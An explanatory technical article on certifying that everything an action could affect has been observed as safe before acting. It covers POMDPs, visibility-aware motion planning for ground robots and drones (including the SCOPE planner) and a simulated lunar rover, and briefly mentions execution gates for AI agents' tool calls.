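# Verifying that everything an action could affect is safe before executing it, when not everything can be seen

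## The rule and the terms it depends on

Robots and software agents usually act on incomplete information. A warehouse robot cannot see behind a shelf, and a program about to delete a folder may never have listed the folder's contents. Some of these systems follow a rule that allows an action only if the system has observed everything the action could affect and found all of it safe. While any part remains unobserved, the system must gather information, choose another action or stop. Versions of this rule appear in path planners for ground robots and drones, in household robots, and in the software between a language model and its tools.

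For an action a, the condition is:

> a may run only if A(a) ⊆ K

A(a) is the *affected set*, everything the action could change or touch. For a motion this is a region of space, and for a tool call it is the files, records or devices that the call reaches. K is the *certified set*, everything shown by observation to be safe, to a stated standard and under stated assumptions. The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely inside", so a motion with 99% of its path in K still fails the test.

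The system needs A(a) before it acts, so A(a) is always a prediction. A robot can compute it from the shape of its body and its intended trajectory. A software agent might expand the wildcard in a delete command into the list of matching files. Underestimating A(a) is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the check passes and the action reaches something that nobody examined, whereas an overestimate only wastes time on things the action would never have touched.

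Everything in A(a) is labeled safe, unsafe or *unknown*, where unknown means that observation has not shown it to be either safe or unsafe. Robot planners often include a third value like this. In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), for instance, a statement such as "the cup is empty" can be true, false or unknown. Unknown needs its own label because further observation may show whether an unknown part of the affected set is safe, while an unsafe part requires a different action however much the system observes. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a path planner for robots with a limited field of view, uses the term *observation obligation* for the unknown part that the robot must see before it continues.

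A *probe* is an action that gathers information and changes little or nothing, such as a sensor scan, a file listing or a dry run. When a probe finds part of the obligation safe, that part joins K. Probes take time. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a maintenance rover at a lunar outpost that could read an item's serial plate in 5.7 seconds. If the rover was already holding the item, putting it down, reading the plate and picking it up again took 153.6 seconds. Getting permission from Earth took 308.5 seconds, and the rover had to send the request early enough for the reply to arrive before Earth set. Their software finds the set of probes that takes the least time while covering the obligation and meeting such deadlines.

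The comparison between A(a) and K takes place at an *execution gate*, a check between planning and acting. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for high-risk actions by AI systems, puts the gate at the last point where a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. Under this specification, unknown, missing, expired or contradictory evidence never counts towards releasing an action. A gate protects only the routes that pass through it, and whoever deploys the system is responsible for making sure that every route does. A system's *fallback* is what it does when it cannot certify an action (wait, stop, ask a person, try something else).

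### Why the likeliest state is not enough

A system works under *partial observability* when its sensors or tools show it only part of the state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of an office robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. Since the robot does not know its current state, it has to plan from a *belief*, which is the set of states it still considers possible, with or without a probability attached to each.

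They also show how a belief changes as a robot moves. The robot is somewhere in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts by assigning each of those three a probability of one third. It then tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it the opposite way, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 10%, 45% and 45%. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%. The fourth cell is now clearly the most likely, but all three remain possible until the robot sees the goal, because any of its moves may have failed.

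Whether the most likely possibility is good enough to act on depends on what happens if it is wrong. Planning research handles this through *preconditions*, statements that must be true for an action to go right, such as "the shelf is empty". In contingent planning, which includes sensing actions, a belief is a set of possible states, and an action is applicable only if every state in the set satisfies its preconditions. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) gives this definition, and *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) also requires preconditions to be valid before execution. The rule about affected sets makes "everything in A(a) is safe" a precondition of this kind.

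Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling action feasibility in POMDPs with boolean-valued preconditions*, use a coastguard robot patrolling a clifftop to show what goes wrong when a planner checks only the most likely state. Suppose the robot may be on any of three squares. On square 1, every move except east takes it over the edge. On square 2, east and west are safe, and on square 3, every move except north is safe. If square 3 is the most likely, the planner will treat south as safe, but south sends the robot off the cliff if it is on square 1 or 2. East is the only move that is safe on all three squares.

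These authors illustrate the requirement but reject it because they think it forbids too many useful actions. East happens to lead to the goal in their example, but it would still be the only permitted move if the goal lay elsewhere. They instead propose an extra information step before each decision. The robot learns which actions are feasible where it actually stands and chooses only among those. *Properly Acting Under Partial Observability with Action Feasibility Constraints* (Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2013) developed this into a general model. The approach requires more computation, since a planner with n actions may have to prepare for 2ⁿ − 1 different sets of feasible actions (15 for the robot on the cliff).

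The strict rule and the 2011 model disagree less than they seem to, because the information step is itself a kind of probe. They do disagree when the information is unavailable. The strict rule then allows only moves that are safe in every possible state, whereas the 2011 model falls back on moves that are safe in at least one. In the cliff example, those moves include south. The 2011 model is therefore only as safe as the source that reports which actions are feasible, and it gives no protection when that source reports nothing.

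### Twelve cells and the price of a collision

Suppose a robot's next move crosses 12 cells of floor. The robot has seen that 10 of them are free. The other two are out of view, and each independently has a 5% chance of holding an obstacle. The chance of a collision is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

The belief here contains four states: both unseen cells free (90.25%), only the first occupied (4.75%), only the second occupied (4.75%), or both occupied (0.25%). A planner that considers only the most likely state would make the move. Under the rule, the robot must look first, because the move is safe in only one of the four states. If the robot sees that both cells are free, all 12 cells are in K and it may make the move. If it sees an obstacle, it needs another route.

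The standard alternative is to minimise expected cost, meaning the cost of each outcome weighted by its probability. The *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), as set out by Kaelbling and colleagues, takes this approach, with an agent that maximises expected reward over time. Suppose a look takes 5 seconds, a collision counts as 40 seconds of delay, and nothing else matters. Moving without looking then loses 3.9 seconds on average, less than the 5 seconds a look takes, so the planner moves. If a collision counts as more than about 51 seconds, the planner also looks first.

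One advantage of this approach is that a POMDP can weigh the value of information against everything else the robot might do, so the robot need not spend five minutes ruling out a scratch. It also needs no separate category of probes. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that asking a question delays the robot and driving forward may teach it something, so in general every action can both affect the robot's situation and provide information. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) goes further and lets an agent attempt any action in any state. Disastrous results go into the table of outcomes, and preconditions are often just a way to save computation.

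But the answer depends on accurate estimates. If the true chance of an obstacle is 20% per cell and not 5%, the risk of the blind move is 36%, and the planner cannot detect the error. Small accepted risks also add up. A robot that makes ten such moves, each with two new unseen cells at 5%, has a 64% chance of at least one collision. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the chance of an obstacle or a penalty for a collision.

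A large penalty for forbidden actions does not guarantee that a planner will avoid them. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues tested this on their navigation problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for a forbidden action. Their standard planner still executed forbidden actions 139 times over 500 simulations. The penalty needed to rule an action out depends on the value of the best plan, which nobody knows until they have solved the problem. Limiting the average cost does not enforce the rule either. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual constrained model, which caps expected cumulative cost. A cap of 0.1 expected collisions would allow the 12-cell move. A ban on entering unseen space is a hard constraint on each step, which is why Goretkin, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2019),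 in *Look before you sweep*, say that their version of robot path planning is not a standard POMDP.

The most direct measurement of the rule's effect comes from the lunar rover. Huang and colleagues ran the same software with different conditions for irreversible actions, such as handing over cargo at a stand that locks it in place. One version required every precondition to be known true, and it executed no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors. The other required only that no precondition be known false, and it executed a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. The team replayed all 2,033 of those hazardous trials. In 2,021 of them, the software had treated an unknown precondition as safe, either because nobody had ever checked it (1,405 trials) or because a check had come back inconclusive (616). The other 12 came from a false entry in the inventory.

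### What the rule leaves open

A ⊆ K is a form with blanks in it, and two systems can both satisfy it while offering very different protection.

The rule doesn't specify what belongs in A(a). For a robot crossing a room, it may be enough to include the space its body passes through, but a robot that puts a pan on a stove affects more than the space the pan occupies. The lunar rover uses a fixed list of 355 statements about equipment and objects in its power-repair missions, and the proof of its safety assumes that each action changes only what its description lists. The check would miss any harm that those 355 statements can't describe.

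Designers must also decide what evidence is enough to add something to K. Sensors make mistakes, so strict certainty is rarely possible, and some systems certify a cell once the probability of an obstacle falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues assume in their proof that sensor readings are true, but 40 of the 5,537 readings in their full simulations (0.72%) were wrong. They found no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, 2 in 1,000 trials at 5%, and 4 at 10%. The system can tolerate some errors because a wrong reading does damage only if it settles a precondition of an irreversible action. However, those trials drew errors independently, so they did not test cases such as a low sun blinding every camera at once. The team lists correlated occlusions as future work.

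How long a certificate stays valid depends on how soon the thing observed could change. A wall will still be there a minute later, but someone may have stepped into a doorway that was empty. The rover rereads equipment telemetry before every action and assumes that nothing changes between the reading and the act. *ETA* (2026), a framework for agents that control robots, requires a new observation after the world changes and before the next decision that depends on the change. It stops safely after three failed attempts to get one. If a command times out, it may still have taken effect, so ETA requires the agent to check instead of simply repeating it.

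However these three are set, a system can obey the rule perfectly and still fail by never acting, like a robot that never leaves its dock. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, argues that if safety depends on a part of the world that nobody has observed yet, certifying an action in advance means either assuming what that part is like or planning for the worst case, which blocks every action subject to any serious constraint. The system therefore needs probes at execution time.

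A system can also run out of permitted probes. Huang and colleagues tried a version of their rover that required the preconditions of every action, even harmless ones, to be known to be true. In 328 of 21,000 trials with accurate sensors, it used up its allowance of planner calls without finishing, and in 319 of those it was unknown whether the gripper held anything, or what it held. Reading a serial plate required an empty gripper, emptying the gripper required a shelf known to be free, and finding out whether a shelf was free required reading a plate. The researchers searched 30 of these situations exhaustively and found no permitted way out in 29.

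The remedy was to apply the strict rule only to actions that the rover cannot undo. For other actions, a wrong guess wastes only time, so the rover may act on a guess once per unverified fact. With this change, no trial with accurate sensors ended in the same deadlock. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for the version that applied the strict rule to every action. When the rover must give up on an irreversible action, it enters a "certified hold" and names the blocked action. Under the paper's assumptions about what the sensors can observe, no policy that waits for verified knowledge could have carried out that action in the rest of the mission.

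## A ground robot that may enter only space it has already seen

In *Look before you sweep*, Goretkin and colleagues defined the problem of *visibility-aware motion planning* with household robots in mind. The robot has a map that shows the walls and the refrigerator but not toys, trash cans or lightweight chairs. It must reach a goal without moving any part of its body into space that its sensor has not yet shown to be empty.

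A robot that sees all around itself can follow this rule by taking steps short enough to stay inside the area it saw from its last position. Many robots see much less. On a humanoid with a camera in its head, the body hides the floor just in front of it, and a large box in its arms would split the view into two narrow cones. A robot with such a limited view sometimes has to go somewhere just to look.

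### The visibility constraint

Each problem has the following parts. A position here includes the direction the robot is facing.

- W, the *workspace*: the flat or three-dimensional space in which the robot moves.
- C, the set of all positions the robot could take up.
- S, the *swept volume*: S(q, q′) is all the space the robot's body passes through on its way from position q to position q′.
- V, the *visibility function*: V(q) is the part of the workspace that the sensor can see from q, given the obstacles on the map.
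- W_obs, the space that the map shows as occupied.
- q₀, the starting position, and a test for whether a position counts as the goal.
- v₀, the space that the robot already knows to be free at the start.

The robot may follow a path q₀, q₁, …, qₙ if no step runs into an obstacle on the map and every step satisfies the *visibility constraint*:

> S(qᵢ, qᵢ₊₁) ⊆ v₀ ∪ V(q₀) ∪ V(q₁) ∪ … ∪ V(qᵢ)

The symbol ∪ joins regions. The left side is the affected set of one step. The right side is the certified set at that moment, the starting region plus everything the robot has seen from the positions it has visited. The view from qᵢ₊₁ doesn't count, because the robot gets it only after arriving. The model also assumes that the robot sees nothing new while moving, which is conservative if the camera keeps running.

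By default, v₀ contains only what the robot can see from its starting position. A robot that can't see the floor around its own body would then be unable to make its first move, so its v₀ must also include some space that it assumes is free without having looked.

The planner also has to use the map to predict what the robot will see. It assumes that the map shows every obstacle and looks for a complete path that would satisfy the constraint. When the robot then sees an unexpected obstacle in its way, it adds the obstacle to the map and plans again. An unexpected box beside the route can also spoil a plan by hiding floor that the planner expected the robot to see. The check before each move therefore has to use the images the robot actually took. *Visibility-Aware Navigation Among Movable Obstacles* (Muguira-Iturralde, Curtis and colleagues, 2022) handles this by having the robot carry out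 only the first action of each plan, update its record of seen space, and then plan again.

### Why the robot may have to come back to the same place

In one of the 2019 test problems, the robot has to end up inside a narrow hallway, facing out. It can't turn around there, and if it backs straight in, it enters space it has never seen. The solution is to drive in camera-first, look down the hallway, back out, turn around and then reverse in.

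While backing out, the robot passes through the same positions it took on the way in. In ordinary path planning this would be wasted driving, because a shortest path never visits a position twice. Here the second visit differs because the robot has now seen the hallway. Goretkin, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez explain in *Motion planning with visual and tactile sensing for safety in uncertain environments* that a planner can check each position separately for collisions, but whether a position meets the visibility constraint depends on how the robot got there.

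The state of the problem is therefore a pair (q, v), where q is the robot's position and v is the region it has seen so far. Including v makes the search far larger. Goretkin and colleagues used a grid with points 12.5 cm apart and 16 headings, which gives a room 10 m square about 102,000 positions. An ordinary planner needs to examine each position at most once. But each set of visited positions can produce a different seen region, and even 20 positions have over a million possible subsets.

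### Four ways to search for a path

All four methods work on a finite graph of positions joined by short motions, such as a grid. A method is *correct* if every path it returns satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if it finds a path whenever the graph contains one. If the only safe route runs between grid points, even a complete method needs a finer grid to find it.

The most direct method searches jointly over the robot's position and the region it has seen. It uses A*, a standard algorithm that extends the most promising partial paths first, and estimates a state's promise from how much of an ordinary path to the goal the robot has not yet seen. The method is correct because it makes only permitted moves, and complete because the number of states is finite. On an easy test, in which a robot with a 30° field of view steers around a corner into a hallway, it found a path in under 10 seconds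 after expanding 500 states. On the hallway that the robot must enter in reverse, it had found no path after more than two hours, with 440,000 states expanded and 2 million more waiting.

A search like this can discard a state if it has already found a way for the robot to reach the same position having seen everything it has seen in that state. Goretkin and colleagues found that this rarely happened, because the robot nearly always sees slightly different regions on different routes. They used a test that needs less computation and discards loops in which the robot visits nowhere new. The two-hour failure happened with that test in use.

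#### Local visibility

Searching over positions alone takes much less computation. In the simplest version, the robot may take a step only if v₀ and the view from its current position together cover it. This works for a robot with a wide view, which can always see where it is about to go. It fails in the reverse-entry hallway, where the robot must rely on something it saw earlier.

A better version stores, with each position, everything the robot would have seen along the first path the search found to it. This version never returns an unsafe path, but it misses some solutions. It never replaces that first record, even if the robot would have seen more along another route to the same position, and it can't send the robot back to a position it has already visited. Muguira-Iturralde and colleagues tested a search of this kind on five variants of a task in which the robot must look into a space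 before moving through it, and the search solved none of them.

Local searches also have a relaxed mode, in which paths may cross unseen space with an added penalty. A relaxed path shows which unseen space lies between the robot and its goal, but the robot never follows it directly.

#### The tree method

Under these assumptions, seen space never shrinks, and the order in which the robot visits a set of positions doesn't affect what it has seen in total. The tree method relies on both facts, which let its search keep one shared record of everything visible from any position it has reached.

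The search takes motions one at a time from a waiting list. If the shared record covers a motion's swept volume, the search adds the new position to a tree, adds the view from there to the record, and adds the motions that start there to the list. If not, the motion goes to the back of the list, because a later view may cover it. Once the search reaches the goal, it builds a path that visits every position in the tree in the order it added them.

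This path is safe because, before the robot first makes any motion, it has visited every position whose view was used to certify that motion. The robot often has to drive back along the tree to get from one position to the next. Driving back must not sweep any new space, so the proof requires S(q, q′) = S(q′, q). Robots that can move in any direction meet this condition, as do round robots steered by two driven wheels. A vehicle that can only drive forwards does not, and could get stuck in a hallway it entered to look around.

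The completeness proof works by contradiction. Suppose a safe path exists but the search gets stuck partway along it. The search has then reached every position on the path up to that point, so the shared record includes everything visible from them. Since the path is safe, those views cover the path's next step. That step is still on the waiting list and the search can take it, which contradicts the assumption that the search was stuck.

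Muguira-Iturralde and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In *Fully Persistent Spatial Data Structures for Efficient Queries in Path-Dependent Motion Planning*, Karnik, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2022) say that a planner can find some safe path in polynomial time, but conjecture that finding the best one is hard. The tree method supports the first claim for robots that can reverse, because each time it adds a position, it has to try each waiting motion at most once. The number of checks is therefore at most the number of positions times the number of motions.

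On the hardest of the 2019 tests, the tree method expanded 62,000 positions in 60 seconds, and a robot following the resulting path would have to visit all of them in order. Goretkin and colleagues say such a path would never be practical.

#### Backward chaining

Their preferred method starts from the goal and works out what the robot needs to see:

1. Look for a permitted path to the goal, given what the robot has seen so far. If there is one, the plan is complete.
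2. Otherwise, find a relaxed path to the goal and take the unseen part of its swept volume. This is the observation obligation.
3. Look for a permitted path to any position from which the robot can see some of the obligation. If there is one, add it to the plan and return to step 1.
4. If there isn't, find a relaxed path to such a viewing position. The unseen part of that path becomes a new obligation, and the planner applies steps 3 and 4 to it.
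5. If the whole chain fails, add a path to any position that shows the robot something new. If no such position exists, report failure.

In step 4, the planner forbids paths through the earlier obligations, so it never plans to view a region by driving through it.

The TwoHallway test shows why step 4 has to repeat. The robot can only enter the goal hallway backwards, and it can only see the far end through a small opening in the side of another hallway. The relaxed path to the goal crosses the unseen hallway, so the planner searches for a way to see it and finds the opening. The path to the opening also crosses unseen space, so seeing that space becomes the next obligation, and the planner finds a permitted path that reveals some of it. The robot can then reach the opening and look through it before backing into the goal hallway.

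To find viewing positions quickly, the planner needs a measure of how close it is to a view of the target. *Visibility-Aware Motion Planning*, an MIT CSAIL project page for students, describes one. The planner computes the distance from every point on the floor to the target, measured around the walls. It then scores each position by the smallest of these distances among the points visible from there. The score is zero if the target is visible and high if all the visible points are far from it.

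The plan is correct because it consists entirely of pieces that passed the strict search. The method is complete because every round either reaches the goal or takes the robot to a new position. The graph is finite, so the robot eventually sees everything it can see, and then the search in step 1 will find a path if one exists. Completeness again requires that the robot can reverse, since otherwise it might trap itself while looking around.

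### How long the planning took

The experiments used a simulated flat robot, 1 m square, that could see 2.5 m ahead. Goretkin and colleagues compared unlimited backward chaining with a version that chains only one level before falling back on looking at anything unseen. The table gives the search times in seconds.

| Task | Chaining | 50° view | 200° view | 350° view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hallway | one level | 5.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
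| Easy hallway | unlimited | 16.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Reverse-entry hallway | one level | 23.4 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Reverse-entry hallway | unlimited | 315.3 | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| TwoHallway | one level | 2,868.3 | 638.5 | 1,952.1 |
| TwoHallway | unlimited | 281.3 | 220.9 | 134.8 |

Both versions solved the reverse-entry hallway that the full search had failed to solve. On TwoHallway with a 50° view, unlimited chaining was about ten times as fast as one-level chaining and gave a path of 43.4 m instead of 63.9 m. One-level chaining can't work back through two views when one depends on the other, so it repeatedly resorts to undirected looking and ends up viewing the whole space.

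On the simpler tasks, unlimited chaining was never faster, and with a 50° view it took 13 times as long on the reverse-entry hallway. The paper attributes this to relaxed paths that sometimes cross unseen space they could have avoided. Each unnecessary crossing adds space for the planner to look at. Unlimited chaining then uses more relaxed paths to plan how to see that space, and those paths can also make unnecessary crossings. A wider view usually shortened the search, but one-level chaining took three times as long on TwoHallway at 350° as at 200°, and the paper doesn't explain why.

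The tested program differed from the one in the proof. To save time, it ran only relaxed searches, then checked each resulting path against the constraint before adding it to the plan. This check keeps the plan safe, but the completeness theorem was proved for the original version. The program also tested swept volumes at sample points along the robot's outline, so it could miss a gap in the seen region that falls between two sample points.

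The visibility check takes much of the planning time because the planner may have to search every earlier position to find out whether the robot has seen a piece of floor. Karnik and colleagues sped this up by storing each path so that the planner retrieves only the positions from which the robot could have seen the space needed for the next motion. This roughly halved planning time on large, complicated layouts, but it used up to about four times as much memory and was slower than the original method on a single plain hallway.

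### Choosing where to take images

The plans assume that the robot takes an image at every position. Taking fewer is better if the robot has to stop for each one or if processing is slow. After planning, Goretkin and colleagues choose which images to take using a *greedy set-cover* algorithm, which repeatedly picks the image that shows the most required space not yet covered. This tends to give a small set, though not always the smallest. The order also matters, because every part of the swept volume must appear in an image taken before the robot gets there.

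The same procedure can steer a head that pans and tilts. The planner first assumes that the robot sees, from each position, everything its head could see by turning. Once it has a path, it uses greedy set cover to choose pairs of body position and head direction. This works only if turning the head barely changes the space the robot takes up. If the head can rise like a periscope, the planner has to include that motion when it plans the path.

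Members of the same MIT group later applied the idea to a real robot arm with a camera on its wrist (Chintalapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Visibility-Aware Task and Motion Planning with Task-Centric Perception*). Their method starts with an ordinary planner that assumes the robot's current estimate of the shapes of objects on a table is correct, then works out what the robot must see before each action. Before picking up an object, the robot must have seen that the space the arm will sweep through is empty and that there is a solid surface where its fingers will close. Before putting the object down, the robot must also have seen something underneath to support it.

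Here the planner chooses camera positions greedily before the robot moves. It picks an unseen point that matters and tries camera positions around it. It rejects any that the arm can't reach, that have a blocked view or that would take the arm through space not known to be empty. Of the rest, it keeps the one that shows the most unseen points, and repeats this until it has covered enough of them. The robot looks at both the object and its destination before picking anything up, because an object in the hand would block the camera.

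In one task, the robot had to move two cleaning supplies onto a tray. Cardboard boxes hid part of the supplies, and the first image didn't show some of the objects already on the tray. The robot succeeded in all 10 trials when it planned where to look, compared with 2 of 10 for a version that had the same memory of past images but never moved just to look. The difference was only one trial in ten in two other tasks, where the object hiding the target also blocked the way to it. The robot had to move that object anyway, and then saw what was behind it. The boxes in front of the cleaning supplies blocked the view but not the arm, so the robot could act without looking first.

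The arm's standard is looser than the visibility constraint. The robot may act once it has seen a fixed fraction of the required points with the right result, so an obstacle could still be at one of the others.

### From a safe plan to a robot that arrives

Goretkin and colleagues prove that their planner will find a path on the map it has, but they make no such claim for the whole cycle in which the robot sets off, discovers an obstacle and plans again. In *dRVG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a result for the whole cycle with another planner. Their robot starts with no map. It scans, then goes to the goal if it has found a safe route and otherwise to a place it hasn't scanned. They prove that it will reach the goal whenever a planner with the complete map and the same set of headings could find a route.

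The proof assumes static obstacles and a perfect sensor that sees in every direction across the whole workspace. It also assumes that the robot and the slightly enlarged outline that the planner uses for each range of headings are *star-shaped*, meaning that a straight line from the center to any other point of the shape stays inside the shape. Under these conditions, a robot at the start of any collision-free motion on the planner's graph can see all the space that the motion would sweep. It never has to go elsewhere to certify a move, whereas needing to do so was the main difficulty in the hallway problems.

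The paper also gives a counterexample with a hook-shaped robot and eight headings. With a complete map, the robot can rotate to its goal. Without one, it can't see part of the space it would occupy at the end, even when it scans from every corner of its body, and the planner has nowhere else to send it. In the paper's experiments, the planner solved all 140 test cases, but it used scans from the corners as well as the center, and the proof covers only center scans.

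Sometimes the robot must move something to get the view it needs. Muguira-Iturralde and colleagues tested the 2019 method in simulation on six kinds of task, with five runs of each. It succeeded in all ten runs where looking was enough and in none of the 20 where the robot had to move an object. Their extension solved all 30. When the extension can't find a permitted path, it first plans one that ignores the visibility constraint, to identify what the robot needs to see. If that doesn't help, it plans one that ignores the movable objects, to identify which one to move. It also enlarges the affected set, because pushed objects, like the robot itself, may not enter unseen space. The simulator gave the robot exact information about which object each pixel belonged to and whether that object could be moved, which a real camera would not provide.

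A robot can also use touch to check space it cannot see. In their work on tactile sensing, Goretkin and colleagues propose letting a robot with a rear bumper back into an unseen hallway, provided it moves slowly enough to stop on contact without damage. Only the bumper may enter unseen space first, and the rest of the body follows through space the bumper has already crossed.

All the guarantees in the 2019 paper assume that the robot knows exactly where it is. A robot that is 10 cm to the left of its estimated position sweeps a 10 cm strip that the planner never checked. The paper leaves such errors to future work. It also assumes that the sensor's reports are correct, so a glass door that the camera misses would count as free space. The definitions allow for three dimensions, but the experiments were two-dimensional, and planning for unknown three-dimensional space came later, in work such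 as *SCOPE*. Seen space also stays certified forever. *Visibility-Aware Mobile Grasping in Dynamic Environments* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is safe only if nothing moves.

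## A drone that must observe the whole volume it will fly through

A drone with a forward-facing camera can usually turn to face the way it is flying, but not when it climbs. It can't hold its nose up to look overhead, because tilting its body also makes it accelerate horizontally. If the route leads up through a hole in a ceiling, the space directly above the drone stays out of view whichever way it faces.

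Planners that ignore the camera's limited field of view do badly in buildings with several levels. *CPA-Planner* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested Raptor, an earlier planner that accounts for obstacles blocking the camera's view but not for the limits of its field of view. Raptor succeeded in 2 of 10 simulated tests with vertical obstacles. The paper's own planner succeeded in 19 of 20 tests of various kinds. On a real drone, it produced a spiral climb, which let a forward-facing camera see the space the drone was about to enter.

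CPA-Planner checks that the camera has already seen the points along the drone's path. But the drone has width, so a propeller can still hit an unseen beam beside that path. In *SCOPE*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues therefore require the drone to have seen all the space its body will pass through, plus a safety margin. This is the 2019 ground robot's visibility constraint in three dimensions. The drone also starts without a map, so it has to discover the building as it flies.

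### How much space one position needs

The planner divides the building into small cubes called *voxels*. A voxel is *free* if the drone has seen that it is empty, *occupied* if the drone has seen an obstacle in it, and *unknown* otherwise. F, O and U are the sets of free, occupied and unknown voxels. The planner treats these labels as correct, which leaves out how a robot determines from noisy readings that a voxel is free.

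The *inflated volume* B(v) is a box around the voxel v that contains the drone's center. In the paper's simulations, each voxel is 0.1 m wide, and the box extends 0.5 m from the center horizontally and 0.3 m vertically. That is five voxels on each side, and three above and below:

> (5 + 1 + 5) × (5 + 1 + 5) × (3 + 1 + 3) = 11 × 11 × 7 = 847 voxels

The drone may be at v only if

> B(v) ⊆ F

The planner forbids a position if even one of the 847 voxels in the box is unknown. The box is large enough to hold the drone at any heading, so the planner never has to rotate it. The box also covers the drone wherever the drone's center lies inside v, including at the edges.

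Neighboring boxes overlap, so each step adds one new layer of voxels. A step sideways adds 11 × 7 = 77 voxels, and a step up adds 11 × 11 = 121. To climb 1 m, the drone needs 847 + (10 × 121) = 2,057 free voxels. The layers added in a climb are all above the drone, where the camera can't point.

The margin also closes off narrow openings. The drone's center has to stay more than five voxels from the nearest occupied one, so a square hole 1.5 m (15 voxels) wide leaves only 5 × 5 columns in which the drone can climb, if the hole lines up with the grid. A hole 3 m wide leaves 20 × 20. The real drone of Yu and colleagues flew up and down among obstacles with gaps as narrow as 0.7 m, which a box 1.1 m wide could not climb through.

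### One map, two graphs

SCOPE builds two graphs from the same map. In both, each voxel connects to its neighbors in all directions, including diagonals.

- The *optimistic graph* contains every voxel where the box would not touch a known obstacle. It treats unknown space as passable.
- The *certified graph* contains only the voxels that satisfy B(v) ⊆ F.

The optimistic graph shows which way the goal probably lies, but the drone may move only on the certified graph. The 2019 planner similarly separated relaxed paths from permitted ones.

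SCOPE avoids looking up 847 voxels for every position by marking the positions that fail. It first marks each position whose box would contain an occupied voxel. It then finds the *frontier*, the free voxels that touch an unknown one, and marks each position with a frontier voxel inside a smaller box of 9 × 9 × 5. The smaller box is enough because the unknown voxel lies one step beyond the frontier voxel. The free voxels left unmarked are exactly the certified ones.

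The definitions also assume that the drone starts in certified space. A forward camera can't establish this, just as it couldn't for the 2019 ground robot.

### From a blocked route to a place to look

The planner repeats the following steps until the drone arrives:

1. Find a route to the goal on the optimistic graph.
2. Follow it on the map to the first voxel that isn't certified, called the *hitpoint*. If there is no such voxel, fly to the goal.
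3. Take the unknown voxels in the hitpoint's box. These are the observation obligation.
4. Search for *viewpoints*, meaning positions and headings from which the camera should see what is missing.
5. If the drone can reach any of them through certified space, fly to the one with the shortest path and look.
6. Otherwise, choose a viewpoint outside certified space, make it a temporary goal and start again from step 1.
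7. After each look, update the map and plan again. If the whole box is now free, the hitpoint has become certified. If the box contains an obstacle, the planner needs another route.

The obligation in step 3 is small because the voxel just before the hitpoint is certified. Its whole box is free, so only the layer added by the last step can contain unknown voxels. That layer has at most 77 voxels for a step sideways, 121 for a step straight up and 247 for a step that is diagonal in all three directions. The backward chaining method of 2019 took all the unseen space along a relaxed path as its obligation. SCOPE deals only with the nearest blockage, which makes sense for a drone without a map because the rest of the route may change after the next observation.

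The requirement to observe the whole volume the drone will fly through also distinguishes SCOPE from exploration planners. Those planners favor views that reveal a lot of unknown space, and such views may not show the hole the drone needs to climb through.

#### How far back the drone must stand

SCOPE first looks for a viewpoint from which the entire box around the hitpoint fits in the picture. The simulated camera sees up to 45° above and below the horizontal and up to 5 m away. Suppose the hitpoint is z meters above the camera and x meters away horizontally. The top of the box then fits in the picture if

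> z + 0.3 ≤ x − 0.71

The 0.3 m is half the height of the box, and 0.71 m is half its horizontal diagonal. To clear a position 2 m above the camera, the drone must therefore stand back about 3 m. The whole box must also be within the 5 m range. Under both conditions, the drone can clear positions up to about 2.4 m above the camera in one look.

The search for viewpoints starts from the voxel just before the hitpoint and spreads outwards. It rejects a viewpoint if a known obstacle blocks the line from the camera to the middle of the box. As with the 2019 robot, this check only predicts what the camera will see. If the prediction is wrong, the drone wastes an observation, but it still moves only through space it has seen.

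If some of the box is still unknown after the look, SCOPE picks one unknown voxel and searches for a view of that voxel alone. This is easier than viewing the whole box, since a single voxel 2 m up needs a distance of only 2 m. In one test with a hole 1.5 m wide, the drone moved between several viewpoints under the ceiling and climbed only after it had seen all the space around the hole.

#### When every viewpoint lies beyond certified space

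Sometimes the drone can't safely reach any useful viewpoint. In step 6, it then makes one of those viewpoints a temporary goal, with its own optimistic route, hitpoint and obligation. The viewpoint required for that hitpoint may also be out of reach, so the process can repeat at deeper levels.

This could make the planner loop, for instance if the only path to a viewpoint led through the space that the viewpoint was meant to reveal. SCOPE prevents this by treating each hitpoint as blocked while planning how to see it. It also keeps a list of viewpoints it couldn't reach and another of hitpoints it couldn't clear.

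If the planner couldn't reach a viewpoint with three hitpoints blocked, it can't reach it with those three and a fourth blocked either, so deeper levels can reuse the failure. The failure may not hold with fewer hitpoints blocked, because unblocking one may open a new route. SCOPE therefore passes failures back up only after it has given up on the hitpoint that was blocked when they occurred. It deletes both lists when the map changes.

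### What the theorem promises

The paper proves that SCOPE will reach the goal after a finite number of looks, under two assumptions:

- Some finite sequence of looks would open a certified path to the goal. The drone must be able to reach each viewpoint through space certified by then, and the viewpoints must be ones that SCOPE's search can generate.
- Sensing is perfect and nothing moves. Each observation correctly changes voxels from unknown to free or occupied, and no voxel ever changes back.

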